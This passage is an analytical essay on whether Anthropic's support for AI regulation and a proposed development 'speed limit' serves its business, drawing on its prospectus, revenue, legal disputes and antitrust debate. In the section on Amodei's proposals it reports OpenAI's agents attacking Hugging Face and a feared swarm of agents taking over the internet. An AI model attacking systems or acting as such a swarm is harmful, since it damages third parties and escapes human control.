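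False statements in a prospectus carry legal penalties, so these warnings deserve more weight than a press release. But companies use this part of a prospectus to list everything that could go wrong, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits. If Anthropic also expected regulation to hurt Google more than itself, it had no reason to say so there. The warnings are therefore good evidence that Anthropic sees drawbacks in regulation, but they do little to rule out that it also sees benefits. Lansing is more suspicious and thinks being "loudly self-aware" about danger is good publicity for the company, which supports the safety bills it prefers.

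Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that Anthropic's core business plan is to use AI to build better AI, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if this fails. He also concludes that Anthropic will let in outside evaluators but will not otherwise slow down alone. Amodei is asking Congress to slow this kind of development. Such a law would interfere with the plan Anthropic has just presented to investors, but it would also make it harder for a competitor to succeed at it first.

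### Revenue and the dates of the laws

Anthropic's revenue rose from $4.6 billion in all of 2025 to $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. Investors valued the company at $965 billion in May. By late October, estimates of its IPO valuation ranged from $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion, according to The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects*.

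Anthropic's growth in 2025 came before any state law on frontier models took effect, so the laws' duties cannot have caused it. The prospect of competitors having to publish a document the following year gave customers little reason to buy more from Anthropic.

California's law, SB 53, was in force by 2026, so that year's growth needs a different argument. Kahn, citing Bloomberg, attributes the growth partly to strong demand for Anthropic's coding tools. Revenue more than doubled between the first quarter and the second, then grew by 45% in the third. Mowshowitz considers 45% disappointing by Anthropic's standards and blames several models that customers disliked, a data retention problem, and the strength of OpenAI's new GPT-6 Astra. SB 53 imposed the same duties throughout this period, so it does not explain why growth surged in the spring and slowed in the summer. Crediting the law with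 any of the growth would require evidence that a competitor lost customers or delayed a product because of it.

Investors might still have paid for protection they expected from later laws. On 30 November, when Amodei published his proposals for legislation, the shares rose about 8% in early trading to $98.85. They had sold for $83 at the flotation, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. But MSCI was adding the stock to its global indexes that day, which forced index funds to buy it, as even Tech Trenches' critical blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* acknowledges. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reported that shares in Salesforce, Adobe and Workday fell after Amodei wrote that Anthropic was replacing outside software with its own. A single day's trading can't separate the effect of possible regulation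 from these other influences.

### Safety as a selling point

A reputation for safety can make a company money without any law. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that many of Anthropic's recruits joined because of some responsible practice it was known for. He asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and says those companies then take more interest in the same practice. Customers sometimes act similarly. The State of AI, a news site, describes talk of extinction as "product differentiation" for Anthropic, and says this talk drew Jacob Coxon, the researcher who resigned in September over the danger from AI.

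Mowshowitz likes this way of spreading good practices but worries that job candidates may mention safety to fit in at Anthropic. The value of a reputation for caution is also hard to measure, because companies don't have to publish how many customers pay more for a careful supplier.

Regulation could reduce the value of Anthropic's reputation for caution. If every developer had to pass the same audits, customers who now prefer Anthropic for its caution could buy from any of them. The more that reputation is worth, the more Anthropic has to lose from such rules. An official audit that publicly ranked developers might have the opposite effect if Anthropic came first. The reputation is also fragile. Anthropic told investors that a safety controversy could be "significantly damaging" even if the company was not at fault.

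### What caution has cost Anthropic

The best-documented setback is Anthropic's dispute with the Department of War, summarised in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026). Anthropic refused to let the government use its models for every lawful purpose, which would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 Trump said he had told all federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, and the department designated Anthropic a "supply-chain risk". A federal district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, ruling that the government had retaliated against it and violated its right to free speech. In September a divided appeals court panel upheld the designation. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case.

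The company warned investors that the dispute could deter customers whatever the courts decide. In June the department promised its forces "a diverse suite of AI capabilities" instead of a single provider, according to Fortune (2026), so competitors have probably taken over some of the work. Export controls imposed on Anthropic's models that month harmed the company further.

Here government policy hurt the cautious developer, the reverse of what Sacks alleges. Critics could fairly answer that the department and Anthropic were arguing about terms of use, not safety laws. Anthropic has also kept its access to the White House despite the hostility there. Trump called it an "out-of-control, Radical Left AI company", but Amodei attended his summit of AI executives in September. Lansing notes that the two also had a private dinner beforehand, at which they reportedly discussed regulation.

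Other costs came from Anthropic's own choices. Replying to Calvin in October, Amodei listed several that he considered commercially painful:

- **Delayed models.** Anthropic had its Mythos-class models in February but did not release them generally until June, when its protections against cyberattacks were stronger. Amodei thinks this used up much of a lead of several months.
- **Strict filters.** Its safeguards against biological weapons also block legitimate work, and competitors advertise their looser filters to biologists.
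- **Forgone sales.** It refuses to sell to companies under Chinese control, including those that operate through third countries.

Amodei gave no revenue figures for these losses, so outsiders can't tell how large they were. Mowshowitz accepts that the choices were expensive, but he thinks other considerations forced Anthropic to make several of them. Calvin had listed counterevidence, including deals for $500 billion in computing power and heavy spending on using AI to speed up Anthropic's research. Amodei called these ordinary business that predated his appeal to slow down.

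In one case, Anthropic's caution sent a customer to an open-weight competitor. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July. Hugging Face could not use Claude to analyse the attack because Claude's safeguards restrict questions about cybersecurity, so it used GLM, an open-weight model from China. The American Conservative presents this as proof that Anthropic wants to disarm everyone else, but Anthropic also lost business because of its safeguards.

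### Amodei's proposals to slow down

The critics' case is strongest against Amodei's recent proposals, since a slowdown could affect competition much more than a reporting duty could. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, dated 12 September, Amodei (2026) argued that companies must improve their models' abilities more slowly, because AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors (recursive self-improvement) and the Hugging Face attack had shown what a swarm of badly behaved agents could do. He feared that a similar swarm could take over the internet within six to twelve months.

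Amodei proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. Anthropic committed to this immediately.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on unchecked progress, with government help where the law stands in the way.
3. Democratic governments seek similar arrangements with authoritarian ones.

He wrote that coordination would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". He meant this as reassurance, but an incumbent would want the same thing.

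In his sequel of 30 November, he turned the idea into five principles for legislation, which Mynavi News sets out. The principles would apply to companies with models at or near the frontier.

| Principle | What the law would require | What Anthropic does now |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Risk assessment | Assessments before release, training and internal use, plus disclosure of serious incidents | Publishes risk reports |
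| Testing and audits | Tests by the government or approved outsiders, with power to block a model | Has outside tests, without a binding veto |
| Embedded evaluators | Access similar to an employee's | Has worked with METR since October |
| Speed limit | A wait of 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model helps build the next one | Is trying a wait of 14 days |
| Standards that rise with ability | Power to halt training or release if a model falls short | Follows its own scaling policy, which no longer includes a pledge to pause |

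Amodei also wants states to remain free to go further in most areas and companies to stay liable for harm even if they have complied with the law. His position is much stricter than the draft bill that leaked in October, both on the role of the states and on the power to block models.

The speed limit would delay Anthropic nearly as much as its competitors. Anthropic already waits 14 days, so a 60-day requirement would add 46 days to its wait, compared with 60 for a competitor that has no waiting period. A 90-day requirement would add 76 days for Anthropic and 90 for the competitor.

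Anthropic also moved the start of training for its next model from November to January. In *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, Constantin (2026) reports that Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" and that more than 100 staff are moving to safety work. The company has paused general releases of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse.

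Tech Trenches objects that outsiders cannot verify the delay because they never saw the original schedule. The prospectus had already listed a delay of "more than a month" as a business risk, and Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 ten days before its shares began trading. These are good reasons not to treat the delay as a proven sacrifice, although Tech Trenches believes that Anthropic did postpone something, because lying about it in a prospectus would be dangerous.

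Others think the proposals are too weak. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* quotes Representative Greg Casar, who has a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders to ban AI "too powerful for humans to control". Amodei rejects even a pause as "infeasible and undesirable".

### Would testing create a "DMV for AI"?

Sacks's objection that models would queue for approval applies most directly to mandatory testing that can block a model's release. The six-week review in the hypothetical approval example would cost Anthropic about $770 million in sales at its current revenue.

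But Sacks's two complaints are hard to reconcile. If long queues would handicap American AI against China, they would handicap Anthropic too, since AI is its whole business. Kahn adds that some of China's AI rules, such as those on labelling AI-generated content, are already stricter than America's.

Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the video start-up Argil, raised a better objection in Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). He said that Amodei wrote at length about aligning AI without addressing how to align the officials who would control it, and that large developers with many lawyers would end up writing the rules. Amodei does want clear procedures for blocking a model, but these alone don't stop a regulator from favouring a company. The government that would run the agency is currently fighting Anthropic in court, so Anthropic can hardly expect favours from it now, though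 that could change under another president.

Open-weight developers have more reason to worry. A company can withdraw a closed model if a problem appears, but nobody can recall weights once people have downloaded them, so a regulator would have good reason to demand more evidence before allowing their publication. A security standard that required developers to protect weights from theft would rule out publishing them. A waiting period would also be hard to enforce after publication, because other companies could build their own next models from the published one.

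These rules would not apply to most open-weight developers as long as their models stayed well behind the frontier, but one that caught up could face harder conditions than a closed competitor. Much would depend on how Congress wrote the standards. Any resulting advantage would go to every developer that keeps its best models closed, whether or not it had been cautious.

### The cartel objection

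When competitors agree to produce less, customers usually pay more, so such agreements are highly suspect under American antitrust law. Amodei acknowledged the problem and asked the government for a "narrow waiver" to allow some conversations about safety.

Critics who agree on little else opposed the request. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" when companies ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time, though The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* notes that he was giving his personal opinion. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes the exemption that companies sought from Congress and regulators as "broad", but Amodei's essay did not request a broad exemption. Hanley and Rao's *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*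 (2026), published in the liberal magazine Washington Monthly, dismissed the request as "a ruse". Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the smaller developer Cohere, did not want "commercially aligned companies" to write the rules. Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir* reported that Sacks accused Anthropic and OpenAI of being a duopoly that wanted a pretext for a cartel.

The legal risk depends heavily on what the companies agree to do. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, a law firm's guide, explains that courts condemn a bare agreement to restrict output, whatever its purpose. If the restriction is part of a legitimate collaboration, courts weigh its benefits against the harm to competition. A joint promise to develop models more slowly is therefore much riskier than joint safety research in which each company sets its own schedule.

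Some lawyers think the companies don't need a waiver. David Lawrence, formerly policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, argued that agreements to prevent a catastrophe increase output and competition in the long run. OpenAI's Chris Lehane also saw no need for a waiver to discuss safety with Anthropic and Google. Even if they are right, that doesn't show the request for a waiver was a ruse, because a company that feared a lawsuit would have asked for the same protection.

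Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reports that four consumers soon sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI (now part of SpaceX) for allegedly agreeing to slow AI. Their complaint relies on the companies' public statements. Google's conduct since then fits the accusation poorly. The company released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, and it says the last one leads a ranking of coding agents.

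The American Conservative develops the cartel argument furthest. Secret discounts tend to undermine a cartel, and the magazine argues that the old railway companies lobbied for published freight rates because these exposed any member that cheated. Embedded evaluators could similarly check that no developer was moving faster than it had promised. This is a good point about private agreements, but an honest safety agreement would need the same checks, so monitoring alone doesn't reveal an agreement's purpose.

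Most of the antitrust problem disappears if Congress imposes the slowdown itself, because each company would be obeying a law instead of an agreement with its rivals. This makes Amodei's principles for legislation easier to defend on antitrust grounds than voluntary coordination. But a law can still restrict competition as effectively as a cartel can.

Coordination could also reduce safety. The European Commission fined carmakers that had worked together on cleaner engines and then agreed not to go beyond the legal minimum. If AI developers settled on a common standard, they might likewise agree, openly or tacitly, not to exceed it.

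### Evaluators with ties to the company

Embedded evaluators would have unusual power over developers, so their independence matters. The American Conservative points out that METR has been partly funded by Open Philanthropy, whose former head, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic. METR says it takes no money from AI companies. Accenture's independence is easier to question, because Anthropic pays it directly.

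These ties justify strict rules on conflicts of interest, but they don't show that METR has been lenient. According to Mowshowitz, METR questioned the methodology of an Anthropic risk report, though it agreed that the risk was low. In November it found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. This finding is hardly reassuring to the public, but it supports Amodei's case for slowing down.

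Mowshowitz is more concerned about access. He says developers have not given evaluators everything an employee would see, partly to protect their trade secrets. An evaluator that saw less at Google than at Anthropic could easily judge the two companies unequally even if it had no bias. Amodei now accepts government approval of testers and auditors as an option, which would make them less dependent on the developers. A licensing office could still come to favour evaluators that the largest companies like.

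### If every leading developer slowed equally

An invented example shows how an equal slowdown could affect competition. Suppose each leading developer produces a new model every six months, and Anthropic is three months ahead of Google. A law then adds two and a half months to everyone's schedule.

Anthropic would still lead for three months at a time, but once every eight and a half months instead of every six, so the share of time it had the better model would fall from half to about 35%. Both companies would produce about 30% fewer models a year, which could save each a lot of money, and customers would wait longer for improvements. The saving fits the cartel theory, but every leading developer would get it, and the leader would give up part of its advantage.

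The example leaves out recursive self-improvement. If the leader's better model helps it build the next one faster, its lead could grow with each generation. A compulsory wait would limit that growth, so it would hurt the leader most. Anthropic may not be the leader for long. In late October, Mowshowitz thought it had the best model, but three weeks later Google claimed first place in coding. A company that is unsure of staying ahead, or has already slowed down on its own, has a commercial reason to want its rivals to slow down too.

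The American Conservative argues that the leading developers want a slowdown because they are losing money. That explanation fits Anthropic poorly. Most of its $80.7 billion loss in the first half of 2026 was an accounting adjustment that reflected its rising value, and its operations brought in $3.9 billion more cash than they used. It had about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June. It owes around $450 billion under cloud computing contracts, most of which it can't cancel, so training fewer models would not quickly reduce its bills. OpenAI and xAI, whose losses the magazine mentions, would have more to gain from lower spending.

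Two of Anthropic's competitors also have a stake in its success. Google owns non-voting shares in the company and expects $111 billion from it for cloud services. SpaceX has agreed to rent it computing power for up to $120.5 billion. If a slowdown did help Anthropic, both companies would receive part of the benefit, even though they are among the rivals it supposedly harmed.

An equal slowdown would most clearly benefit developers that the law did not cover. Amodei believes American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. If each new American model took two and a half months longer and Chinese developers kept their pace, that lead would disappear within three to five generations of models. Chinese developers that learn by copying American models would also slow down, so they might take longer to catch up. Smaller American companies could also close some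 of the gap, until they were near enough to the frontier for the law to cover them.
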